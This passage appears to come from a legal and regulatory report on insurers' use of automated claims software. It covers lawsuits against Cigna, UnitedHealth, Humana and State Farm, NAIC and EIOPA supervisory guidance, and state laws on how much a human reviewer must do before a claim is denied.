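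The Cigna plaintiffs invoked ERISA's exception for state laws that regulate insurance. A California statute allows only a licensed physician or another licensed, competent health professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that this statute fell within the exception. Judge Dale Drozd reasoned that it limits the bargains insurers can offer, because a Californian can no longer accept a lower premium for letting a program decide what is medically necessary. The plaintiffs could therefore rely on the statute through California's unfair competition law.

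### What the judge said about pushing the button

The plaintiffs also claimed that Cigna had breached its duty under ERISA to follow the terms of their plans. They said the plans promised that "a Medical Director" would decide what was medically necessary.

When the meaning of a plan is disputed, the judge normally decides it afresh. But many plans give the administrator discretion to interpret their terms, and the judge then asks only whether the administrator abused that discretion. An insurer can therefore win even if the judge would have read the plan differently.

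Drozd assumed, without deciding, that Cigna was entitled to this deference, but still ruled against the company on this point. In his view, Cigna had interpreted the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that interpretation contradicted the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion. On the California statute, he took the 1.2-second figure as true and reasoned that doctors working at that speed couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

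Drozd didn't rule on whether Cigna's doctors had exercised any discretion. Courts defer to an administrator because the plan entrusted the decision to its judgement, so policyholders can argue that if nobody judged the claim, there is nothing to defer to. Drozd didn't need to consider this argument, because Cigna's reading of the plan failed even with deference. His ruling settles, for that stage of that case, what the promise of a medical director's decision means, but not whether Cigna broke that promise.

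Cigna won the one dispute that was decided on evidence. Dr Julie Kessel, a medical officer at the company, stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider. She found no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California therefore found that Cigna had never used PxDx to review those three plaintiffs' claims, and that the three couldn't challenge its use.

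An insurer's records of which tool handled which claim can therefore determine who can sue. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, said he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's 2023 article, but one of his denial letters had mentioned it in 2016. The letter helped Cigna argue successfully that two of his claims were filed too late, although his claim for breach of duty survived.

The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He gave them permission to try again.

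By August 2026, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that lawyers for both sides signed that month. The lawyers planned to question Cigna's last corporate witness in mid-October. They asked the judge to set a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, where a judge decides whether a few people may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

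### nH Predict and the pressure to agree

The UnitedHealth and Humana cases concern Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide federal health cover for older and disabled Americans. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides when to stop paying. Both companies have used nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how much care a patient will need by comparing their diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients.

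A prediction of this kind is an average. Even if similar patients went home after 17 days, a woman who lives alone on the third floor and fell again on day 12 may need 30. For her to get the longer stay, a reviewer would have to notice the fall and be free to approve the extra days.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the plaintiffs in *Barrows v. Humana* allege that Humana's employees can't depart from nH Predict's result, and that Humana disciplines and dismisses those who do. This differs from the allegation that Cigna's doctors didn't assess the claims. If Humana's employees weren't allowed to act on their own assessments, their review would be nominal however long they spent on each file.

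Both insurers say the lawsuits misdescribe what the program does. UnitedHealth has told the court that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise". Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) uses the same phrase and says the company decides solely on Medicare's criteria for nursing facility care. No court has yet decided whether either description is accurate.

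### Why the contract claims survived

Federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override all state laws except those on licensing and solvency. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which the families of two patients who had died brought in 2023, Judge John Tunheim dismissed the insurance bad faith claim and several others in February 2025. Becker's reports in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* that he allowed two claims to continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing.

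UnitedHealth's documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge could compare that statement with what the company did without deciding whether Medicare should have covered anyone's care. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), he wrote that the two claims required only "basic contract principles". He later limited them to breaches of the written coverage terms, so the implied promise of good faith gives the plaintiffs much less than a bad faith claim would.

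Patients must normally finish Medicare's long appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that Tunheim held the requirement applied but let the case proceed anyway.

The Kentucky court took a similar approach in the Humana case in August 2025. The plaintiffs had already conceded that federal law barred their bad faith claim and two others. The court treated most of the remaining claims as complaints about the process Humana had promised. *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that federal law did not block those claims. Humana has kept its objections for a possible appeal.

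Humana may have the best defence based on the wording of its alleged promise. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes that promise as one to "work with" members' doctors to help them get "the most appropriate care". An insurer could use a program for every decision and still argue that it had done that. This argument is harder to make for UnitedHealth, which referred to physicians, and harder still for Cigna, which promised a medical director.

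The Humana plaintiffs say they paid premiums for individual assessment by professionals and received a cheaper service, and they want compensation. On this theory, they needn't prove that any denial was wrong, and they can claim for everyone who bought the plan, including people who never fell ill. The result resembles Washington's rule that a policyholder can sue over a bad investigation even if the insurer was right about coverage. The loss is hard to price, though, because nobody sells the same plan both with and without a doctor's review.

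UnitedHealth also wants to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier, and in August 2026 the plaintiffs opposed the request in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### What a 90% reversal rate leaves out

The Humana plaintiffs allege that "over 90 percent" of patients' claim denials are reversed on appeal. But they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as JD Supra reports, so the reversal rate alone doesn't show how often the software is wrong, though people often repeat figures like this as though it were wrong nine times in ten.

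Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims. At those rates, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials. Based on the appeals alone, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

Patients with the strongest cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate across all denials. But a confused 85-year-old with no family nearby may have a strong case and never send the form, so denials that aren't appealed can't be presumed correct.

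A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made an error, because the patient may have sent records that the reviewer never had. The plaintiffs also say that Humana pays most claims that reach an administrative law judge in order to end the case, and such a payment doesn't show who was right. One patient could also account for several reversals. The plaintiffs say Sharon Merkley received seven denials of the same care within 30 days, each after a successful appeal.

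Even a true error rate wouldn't show what the software contributed, because doctors working without it also make mistakes. To measure its contribution, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials made with the software and a random sample of those made without it, in both cases without seeing the original result. Still, a 90% reversal rate would be a good reason for an insurer to carry out that check.

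### What UnitedHealth must hand over

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents and answers. It wanted to deal first with whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs, and then ask for judgment on that point. The court refused in September. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the court expected a split to cause delay and duplicate work.

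UnitedHealth's proposal seems reasonable because it addresses the disputed fact directly, but it could miss evidence that the doctors weren't free to disagree. If a doctor signed every denial, the patients' files might show a doctor's decision each time. Evidence of pressure on the doctors would more likely be in training materials, performance targets and disciplinary records, which cover far more than a few patients.

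The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted the plaintiffs access to much of this material in March. UnitedHealth must produce its policies and training documents on nursing facility claims dating back to January 2017, two and a half years before it says it began using nH Predict. The plaintiffs can then compare how staff worked before and after the company adopted the tool. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care.

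The order also lets the plaintiffs see what nH Predict's developers wanted it to achieve, including whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. They may see what savings UnitedHealth expected on this care when it bought naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised the program.

UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, or general figures on its revenue and profits. The court also refused to order it to produce the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The plaintiffs probably have little need for the code to show whether people exercised judgement, because that depends more on what managers told them to do with the prediction. They would need it more to show that the predictions were bad.

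The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee as one reason for going back to 2017. The court said the report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong, or how much of it was due to the program rather than the new staff and procedures that came with it.

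In May 2026 the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for discovery and class certification. The plaintiffs still have to win class certification and then prove that doctors and clinical staff didn't make the decisions.

### When the software acts before the adjuster

*Huskey v. State Farm*, the best-known property case over automated claims handling, challenges a step that comes before sign-off. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued in 2022 after what she describes as long delays to her hail damage claim. She alleges that State Farm screens claims for possible fraud with automated tools that subject Black homeowners to more scrutiny and longer waits than white homeowners.

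Her case relies on the Fair Housing Act, a federal law against housing discrimination. The Act allows claims for "disparate impact", where a practice harms one racial group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Her lawyers used a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, in which Black homeowners reported slower payment and more demands for paperwork. State Farm disputed that the survey was enough to connect any racial difference to its claims process. In September 2023, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed part of the case but let a disparate impact claim continue.

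The court decided only that the allegations were plausible. A survey can show that two groups had different experiences, but not whether the difference came from a fraud model, the adjusters or the claims themselves. Finding the cause would require State Farm's own data on which claims the tools flagged and what happened to those claims afterwards.

Careful review by an adjuster wouldn't necessarily solve the problem Huskey describes. An adjuster could investigate every flagged claim fairly and pay each one in full, and Black homeowners would still wait longer if the model flagged their claims more often. The adjuster couldn't notice this, because the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of claims.

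### What a homeowner could take from the health cases

National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the principles of the UnitedHealth discovery ruling apply widely to other types of insurance. It says the court granted the plaintiffs' motion, but the court granted only parts of it. The argument is still plausible for documents about how staff used a program. It is weaker for the contract claims, because *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) ties the discovery to whether UnitedHealth kept its promises about who would decide.

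Unlike the health plaintiffs, the homeowner with the kitchen leak can sue for bad faith under her state's law, because neither ERISA nor Medicare governs an ordinary home policy. But her policy may well promise only to pay for covered damage, without specifying what kind of person will decide her claim. If so, she couldn't bring the kind of claim that survived against UnitedHealth. She would have a better chance if her insurer advertised "every claim reviewed by an experienced adjuster."

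Her lawyer could still ask for the same kinds of evidence. Useful documents would include the instructions for deciding from photographs that damage is old, the number of claims an adjuster must close each day, and any warnings to adjusters who paid more than the program recommended. Forecasts of savings on water claims could suggest a motive. If seepage refusals jumped after the insurer adopted the program, the insurer would need to explain why, though it might have a good explanation, such as better photographs.

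A judge or jury would then have to decide how much the adjuster needed to do, and the health cases offer little help. Drozd's ruling comes closest, but Drozd was interpreting a promise that a medical director would decide, and assumed that the doctors did almost nothing. No court in these cases has yet heard the evidence and decided whether a reviewer who spent 40 seconds or four minutes on a claim exercised real judgement.

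## What do insurance supervisors expect of an insurer's AI governance?

A state insurance department can investigate nominal review without waiting for a lawsuit. It can examine how an insurer handles claims, demand internal documents and compare thousands of files. Since December 2023, American supervisors have had a common statement of what they expect from insurers that use AI, the NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), usually known as the Model Bulletin.

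The bulletin tells insurers to match their controls to the risk their AI poses, considering factors such as how much people take part in the final decision. An insurer could therefore argue that its claims software needs lighter controls because an adjuster approves every result. That argument is reasonable only if the adjusters really assess the claims, because lighter controls are dangerous when they don't.

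### Legal force and adoption

The Model Bulletin is a template that a state's insurance department completes with its own name and statutes and sends to the insurers it licenses. The bulletin sets no penalties of its own and relies on laws that already apply, including the state's version of Model 900, the act on unfair claims practices. The NAIC says it doesn't aim "to prescribe specific practices", and it accepts that insurers may show they comply with the law in other ways.

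The legal standard for decisions is firmer. An insurer's decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools it uses. If the kitchen pipe burst the week the homeowner reported it, the decision to withhold $13,600 was inaccurate, even if an adjuster approved it.

About 24 states had adopted the bulletin by March 2026, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. In October, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* still put the figure at roughly half the states. Insurers in the other states must obey their states' claims laws, but their supervisors haven't endorsed the bulletin's account of good governance.

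### The written programme

The NAIC expects every insurer to have a written programme for AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. The programme should include uses such as claim payment and fraud detection. It should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit, and follow each system from design to retirement. Senior managers should run it and answer to the board or a board committee. The insurer should also have procedures for telling affected consumers that it uses AI.

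Some of the suggested contents directly concern sign-off. The NAIC wants insurers to consider documenting who has authority over what, how independent the decision-makers are, when staff must escalate a problem, and how the company trains and supervises them. In the kitchen leak case, those documents should show whether the adjuster could reject the finding of long-term seepage and whether anyone had taught them when photographs are poor evidence of it.

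The programme should also cover testing, and the bulletin suggests measuring a model's performance against expert review as one method. This works if experienced adjusters decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's answers. If the insurer instead counts ordinary approvals as expert review, adjusters who approve 99% of recommendations in 40 seconds each would make the model appear 99% accurate, even though their approvals show only that they rarely disagreed with it.

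### Which harms count

The bulletin's central purpose is to reduce the risk of an "Adverse Consumer Outcome", meaning a decision that hurts the consumer in a way that violates the insurance standards the department enforces. A correct refusal to pay for old rot isn't an adverse consumer outcome, even though it is bad for the homeowner. Refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation could be one, because Model 900 lists that as an improper practice.

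Under this definition, an insurer can't tell which refusals broke the rules until someone has checked them. An insurer that looks only at complaints and lost lawsuits will miss improper refusals that policyholders accepted. To find those, it would have to review a wider group of adverse decisions, including many that turn out to be right.

The NAIC also wants controls to reflect the "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers", defined as the severity of the economic impact a consumer might suffer. Under this definition, a delay or fraud accusation counts only to the extent that it costs the consumer money. The definition also covers only the harm to each consumer individually. A model that wrongly takes $200 off each of 50,000 claims does little harm to any one policyholder but costs policyholders $10 million in total. The bulletin partly addresses this by requiring controls to reflect the risk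 of a violation as well as its severity, so an insurer shouldn't dismiss a small error that happens constantly.

### Does a human in the loop lower the controls?

The bulletin lists five factors for an insurer to weigh when it assesses the risk of an AI system: the nature of the decision, the potential harm, "the extent to which humans are involved in the final decision-making process", how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the consumer, and its reliance on outside data and systems.

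The NAIC doesn't define "involved", so it's unclear whether the person needs any experience of claims, must look at the evidence, or can refuse to approve the result. "Extent" could mean the share of decisions that a person signs or how much the person contributes to each decision. An insurer whose adjusters approve every claim in 40 seconds has complete human involvement in the first sense but may have almost none in the second.

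It is fair to infer from the bulletin that more human involvement justifies lighter controls, though the bulletin never states it. Controls should be proportionate to risk, and a competent adjuster who checks each claim will catch some of the software's errors. An insurer has good reason to monitor a model more closely when it refuses claims by itself than when an experienced adjuster investigates every proposed refusal.

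The inference depends on the adjuster catching errors. Suppose two insurers buy the same model for dating water damage. The first lets the model refuse claims automatically and, recognising the danger, has specialists recheck a random sample of refusals every month. The second has an adjuster sign each refusal, so it rates the model as low risk and tests it once a year. If those adjusters approve every refusal they see, the second insurer's customers are worse off than the first's, because they get the same automated decisions with less testing.

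An insurer in the second position has misjudged its own risk, so its controls are too weak for the system it actually operates. A supervisor could criticise it for that without deciding that any particular refusal was wrong. Punishing it under Model 900 would require more, such as evidence that refusing claims without a reasonable investigation had become a general business practice.

The July 2023 draft of the bulletin referred to the extent to which humans were "in-the-loop". The October revision, in the NAIC's *Use of Algorithms, Predictive Models, and Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), replaced that with the present phrase. The change probably helps a little, because an employee who only sorts new claims might count as being in the loop but doesn't take part in the final decision. It doesn't help with an adjuster whose only part in the decision is clicking "approve".

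Other changes made the bulletin stronger. The July draft "encouraged" insurers to adopt a written programme, while the October draft and the final bulletin say they are "expected" to. The revision also added that decisions must not be "inaccurate". But it dropped a suggestion that insurers record the qualifications of the people with roles in the AI programme. Those people weren't necessarily the adjusters who review claims, but an insurer that recorded their qualifications might well have considered its adjusters' qualifications too.

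The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, objected to other parts of the July draft. In a letter published by the NAIC (2023), it argued that boards should know about AI programmes but shouldn't have to approve them, because the technology changes too quickly. The final bulletin broadly follows that advice. The association didn't highlight human involvement as a concern, which is unsurprising if insurers expected the factor to count in their favour.

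### Responsibility for a vendor's system

Many insurers buy their claims software, so an adjuster may have to review the output of a model that another company built. Under the bulletin, the insurer should investigate the vendor and its system, and it can't blame the vendor for a bad refusal, because it must make sure that the resulting decisions meet the legal standards that apply to insurers.

The July draft would have made insurers require vendors to maintain their own AI programmes and submit to audits. The life insurers replied that many vendors don't specialise in insurance, hold no insurance licence and might refuse such terms, leaving insurers with fewer products. They proposed keeping only vendors' promise to cooperate with supervisors' inquiries. The final bulletin drops the requirement for a vendor's own programme but keeps audit rights and cooperation, "where appropriate and available".

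That compromise leaves a gap in human review. If a vendor won't explain which signs in a photograph its model treats as seepage, the adjuster can disagree with the finding but can't examine the reasoning behind it. An update can also change the model without the adjuster's knowledge, and a year of good estimates is then little reason to trust the next one. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* describes an August 2026 presentation to supervisors that covered both problems, measuring risk by how quickly a system's behaviour can change and by whether the insurer can test, challenge and override a system it depends on.

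Supervisors may eventually regulate vendors more directly. In March 2026, an NAIC working group was still discussing revisions to a proposed framework for outside data and models (Silverstein, 2026). In the meantime, Mondaq expects supervisors' questions to insurers to indirectly affect other companies, including third-party administrators, which handle claims for insurers.

### What an examiner can ask about human review

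Under the Model Bulletin, an examiner can ask for an insurer's AI policies, training materials, test results and vendor contracts, and for any other information the department considers relevant. That could include claim files and records of how long each reviewer spent on them. The insurer can expect these requests whether or not it has a written programme.

The NAIC has been developing a questionnaire for applying those general powers, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* (formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool), which contains optional exhibits for examiners. Exhibit A covers the number and uses of an insurer's AI systems, Exhibit B covers governance, and Exhibits C and D cover high-risk models and their data.

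Under Version 5.0, which the NAIC released for comment in August 2026, a model has "direct consumer impact" if it automates a decision or advises the person who makes it, with no exemption for systems with a human in the loop. The examples include claim denials and settlements. The kitchen leak model would meet this definition because it recommended a payment that the adjuster then approved.

The definition leaves out models that only "support" a decision. Home insurers gave that label to most of their image models in the NAIC's earlier survey. An examiner who accepts the label without checking could overlook a model that effectively sets payments.

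Exhibit B asks whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system handles high volumes, how the insurer finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The answers are more informative when read together. Suppose 20 adjusters review 600 recommendations a day. Working eight hours without a break, each adjuster could spend an average of 16 minutes on a claim. If the insurer then cuts the team to five, that average falls to four minutes, but the insurer can still truthfully report a human in the loop.

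Version 7.0 deals more directly with nominal review. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners using it should consider whether the reviewer is qualified to evaluate the tool's performance and has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision. They should also consider whether overrides actually happen and are recorded, and whether the insurer can show that its review process works, for instance through override and escalation rates.

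This guidance fills in much of what the Model Bulletin left undefined. An examiner reviewing the kitchen leak claim could ask how often adjusters had rejected a finding of seepage, what they knew about water damage, and whether they saw the homeowner's photographs or only the recommended payment. An insurer that had reduced its controls because a person approved each claim would need to produce evidence about that person's work.

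Version 7.0 also makes clear that examiners can request supporting documents along with answers, so they needn't accept managers' descriptions of their own controls. The insurer would then have to prove Imsirovic's most common answer, "a human is in the loop". But the NAIC declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed. Existing examination handbooks guide whether examiners accept an answer or check it, so scrutiny could vary a good deal between states.

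Version 7.0 also now lets supervisors leave out some predictive models, including rule-based systems and fixed formulas, which could weaken the tool for claims. According to Legal 500, the reason is that rate filings, which insurers submit to justify their prices, already provide enough oversight of such models. That makes sense for a pricing formula, but a rate filing wouldn't normally show how a program decides claims. An examiner who excluded every rule-based system could miss programs like Colossus and Cigna's PxDx.

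The insurers also failed to get the definition of "Adverse Consumer Impact" in version 7.0 changed. Unlike the bulletin's definition of an adverse consumer outcome, it doesn't require the effect on the consumer to break a rule. The industry worries that it could cover lawful decisions such as refusing to renew a policy. The wider definition seems better for claims, because an examiner has to look at refusals before knowing which were unlawful.

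### The pilot and a possible model law

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the questionnaire in March 2026. According to the NAIC, some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. Supervisors may adapt their questions to an insurer's answers, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the trial was due to run through September, but that the NAIC warned some states might need longer.

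The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November 2026. A Legal 500 article dated 18 November still described adoption as planned. The exhibits would be optional even after adoption, and version 5.0 states that its questions about AI programmes don't create new requirements.

States that enacted a model law could make some of these expectations binding. In September 2025, the working group discussed one law that would require insurers to disclose which AI systems and data they use, and another limited to health insurance. Some commenters preferred to encourage more states to adopt the existing bulletin, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2025). According to later minutes (NAIC, 2025), Commissioner Humphreys said that no decision had been made, and David Snyder, of a property insurers' trade association, said that the industry saw no need for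 a model law.

### Colorado, New York and California

Colorado has its own binding rules. Regulation 10-1-1 took effect for life insurers in 2023, and the state extended it to private motor insurers and health benefit plans in 2025. It covers external consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, and the models that use it. Insurers must keep an inventory of these models, supervise vendors, report to the state and maintain a governance framework designed to detect and prevent unfair discrimination.

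The regulation covers claims as well as underwriting and pricing, because the Colorado statute behind it counts claims management as an insurance practice. A motor insurer that used credit scores in a claims fraud model would therefore have to include that model in its framework. A model that estimates repair costs only from photographs of the car would probably fall outside the regulation because it uses no external consumer data. The kitchen leak model would too, because the regulation doesn't apply to home insurers.

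Mondaq describes Colorado as the only state to impose new requirements through legislation, but says that implementing rules "have yet to be adopted". That can't be true of Regulation 10-1-1, so Mondaq may be referring to the state's separate, broader AI law.

New York's Circular Letter No. 7, which the state's Department of Financial Services issued in July 2024, covers underwriting and pricing but not claims. Like the Model Bulletin, it explains how the department applies existing law. It expects insurers to test AI systems and external consumer data for unfair discrimination, give consumers reasons for adverse underwriting and pricing decisions, and take responsibility for vendors' tools. New York's general laws on claims handling still apply when a model recommends refusing a claim. The state's supervisors can also investigate claims software, as they did when they helped lead the examination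 of Allstate's use of Colossus.

Colorado's and New York's rules focus on discrimination between groups of consumers. Careful review of single files can't reveal that kind of harm, so an insurer still has to test its model across many claims. But a seepage model could pass every discrimination test and still be wrong about this homeowner's cabinets, because it misreads photographs of stained wood equally badly for everyone.

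California's insurance department hasn't yet proposed any specific requirement for human review of claims. It has opened a survey on responsible AI and planned a public workshop for 15 December 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*. The survey answers will inform future rules.

### The European supervisor's approach

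The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors in the European Union, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. Like the Model Bulletin in the United States, the opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, but EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors. It covers claims handling as well as pricing and underwriting. It matters particularly for home and motor claims because the EU's AI Act lists only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk insurance uses.

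EIOPA expects an insurer to assess how much harm a system could do and then choose controls in proportion. The assessment should consider factors such as how many customers the system affects, how sensitive the data is and how far the system acts on its own. A model that refuses thousands of claims automatically would need stronger controls than one that helps an employee find a clause in a policy.

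A person's involvement can lower the assessed risk under this approach too, because it makes the system less autonomous. But EIOPA also expects human oversight as a control, alongside data governance, record-keeping, explanations, and checks on accuracy and security. The insurer has to assign responsibility for oversight and train the people who carry it out. An insurer with nominal review therefore can't treat the adjuster's presence as a reason to do less, because its supervisor should also check the oversight itself.

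The opinion calls for records of the data and methods behind a system, so that the insurer can trace and reproduce its results. For the kitchen leak, such records might show which version of the model assessed the photographs and what it had been trained to classify as seepage. They wouldn't show whether the adjuster considered the plumber's account, so the insurer would also need a record of the adjuster's reasons.

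EIOPA also holds insurers responsible for AI systems they buy from vendors. If a vendor keeps details secret, EIOPA expects the insurer to obtain assurance in other ways, such as contract terms and audits. In 2021, an expert group convened by EIOPA accepted that an insurer may sometimes use other governance measures to compensate for a model that is hard to explain. Closer human review could be one such measure, but a reviewer who can't learn why a model reached its answer has less to go on when deciding whether to reject it. The review would help most where the adjuster can get evidence without the model, for example by visiting the kitchen.

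### Enforcement so far

The NAIC's documents on its questionnaire and the law firms' accounts of the pilot mention no penalty against an insurer for nominal review of AI recommendations. This is weak evidence that supervisors have found no violations, because the documents are mainly about how to examine insurers, and supervisors keep much of what they learn in examinations confidential. The NAIC has examiners ask whether an insurer has faced action over a high-risk model, including informal agreements that the public might never hear about.

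The closest precedent is still the 2010 settlement with Allstate over Colossus, in which supervisors analysed claims data in bulk but didn't review individual files. The same approach could reveal that adjusters almost never changed an AI recommendation. To find out whether the adjusters had good reason to agree, examiners would have to open a sample of the files and assess the claims themselves.

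## Which American laws require a human to decide, and what must that person do?

Most American laws that require a person to decide a claim apply to health insurance. No state appears to have enacted one specifically for home or motor claims, though Florida came close in March 2026 and New Jersey was considering a bill that November. The health laws are still relevant to the kitchen leak claim because the property bills use much of the same wording. Small differences in that wording determine whether an insurer could lawfully refuse to pay $13,600 on the basis of a 40-second approval.

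### The Medicare Advantage rule

In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans at issue in the UnitedHealth and Humana lawsuits. For coverage from January 2024, an insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary must consider the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before the insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

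In February 2024, CMS published guidance on how the rule applies to algorithms. An insurer may use an algorithm to help with a decision but remains responsible for following the rule. A program that bases decisions on data from many other patients, without considering the patient's own history, doesn't comply. In CMS's example, software may predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but the insurer can't stop paying based on that prediction alone.

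In the earlier example, a patient fell on day 12 of a predicted 17-day stay. Stopping payment on day 17 breaks the rule if nobody at the insurer has read about the fall, even if a doctor signs the refusal. It is less clear whether the insurer breaks the rule if a nurse reads the notes and summarises them accurately for the doctor, who then approves the refusal in 40 seconds. The rule requires the doctor to review the decision but doesn't specify how much of the file the doctor must read.

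### Five requirements applied to a 40-second approval

In 2024, California passed a law on AI in health coverage decisions. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to Mondaq, and several more states passed laws in 2026. Most of these laws impose at least two of five requirements.

The table applies each requirement to the kitchen leak as if it covered home insurance. It assumes that the adjuster had done no earlier work on the claim and looked only at the recommendation, the summary and the draft letter. One requirement comes from Alabama's Senate Bill 63, a health insurance law that Mondaq quotes. Two come from Colorado laws, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) on health insurance and its *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on automated decisions in general. The others come from the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), which would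 have covered property claims but never became law.

| Requirement | Example of the wording | Source | Would the approval pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole-basis rule | No denial "solely on the output of an artificial intelligence system" | Colorado General Assembly, HB26-1139 | Unclear. It depends on whether approval alone counts as a second basis. |
| Named decision-maker | Decisions must "always be made by a licensed physician or other healthcare professional" | Mondaq, on Alabama's SB 63 | Probably, if the person signing has the right licence. |
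| Independent judgement | Analysis "independently of any artificial intelligence system or machine learning system" | Florida House of Representatives, HB 527 | No. |
| Review of the individual record | The reviewer "considers relevant, available primary evidence" | Colorado General Assembly, SB 26-189 | No, because the adjuster didn't open the photographs. |
| Reasons or attestation | A statement that AI "did not serve as the sole basis" | Florida House of Representatives, HB 527 | On paper, yes. The insurer can print the statement in every letter. |

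The sole-basis rule is the hardest of the five to interpret. Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, applies such a rule to health insurance, so software can't be the sole basis for a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. "Basis" seems best read as "reason". Under such a rule, an adjuster who refused to pay for the cabinets only because the software found seepage would have used the software as the sole basis. An insurer could argue that the adjuster's approval was a second basis, but then the rule would prohibit only refusals that no person had approved.

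Colorado's HB26-1139, which takes effect in January 2027, is more favorable to the insurer. It prohibits a denial based on AI output alone "without human review and approval", which suggests that review and approval are enough. The reviewer must be a clinician or other regulated professional who is competent to evaluate the medical issues, and someone must check the plan's terms. The AI system must base its determination on the patient's own history, but the law doesn't expressly require the clinician to read that history, so a competent doctor who relied on the system's summary might comply.

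Indiana made nearly the opposite choice in House Bill 1271, enacted in March 2026. The law covers downcoding, where an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. According to Mondaq, an employee or contractor must review the patient's medical record before an insurer can use an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding on grounds of medical necessity. Mondaq mentions no qualification that this person must have. Under a similar rule for home insurance, someone would have to review the homeowner's photographs and the plumber's invoice, but that person might not know what old water damage looks like.

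Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Washington's SB 5395, which took effect in June 2026, has similar requirements, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A 40-second sign-off would probably fall short of both laws' requirements unless the reviewer already knew the file.

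Requiring a qualified reviewer is a much weaker safeguard than requiring independent judgement. According to Mondaq, Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would require a "qualified human professional" to review each determination, but would not require independent judgement or prohibit reliance on the AI's output. A qualified reviewer could therefore spend 40 seconds on each determination and agree with the AI every time. The bill was still pending in July 2026.

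### Laws that require independent judgement

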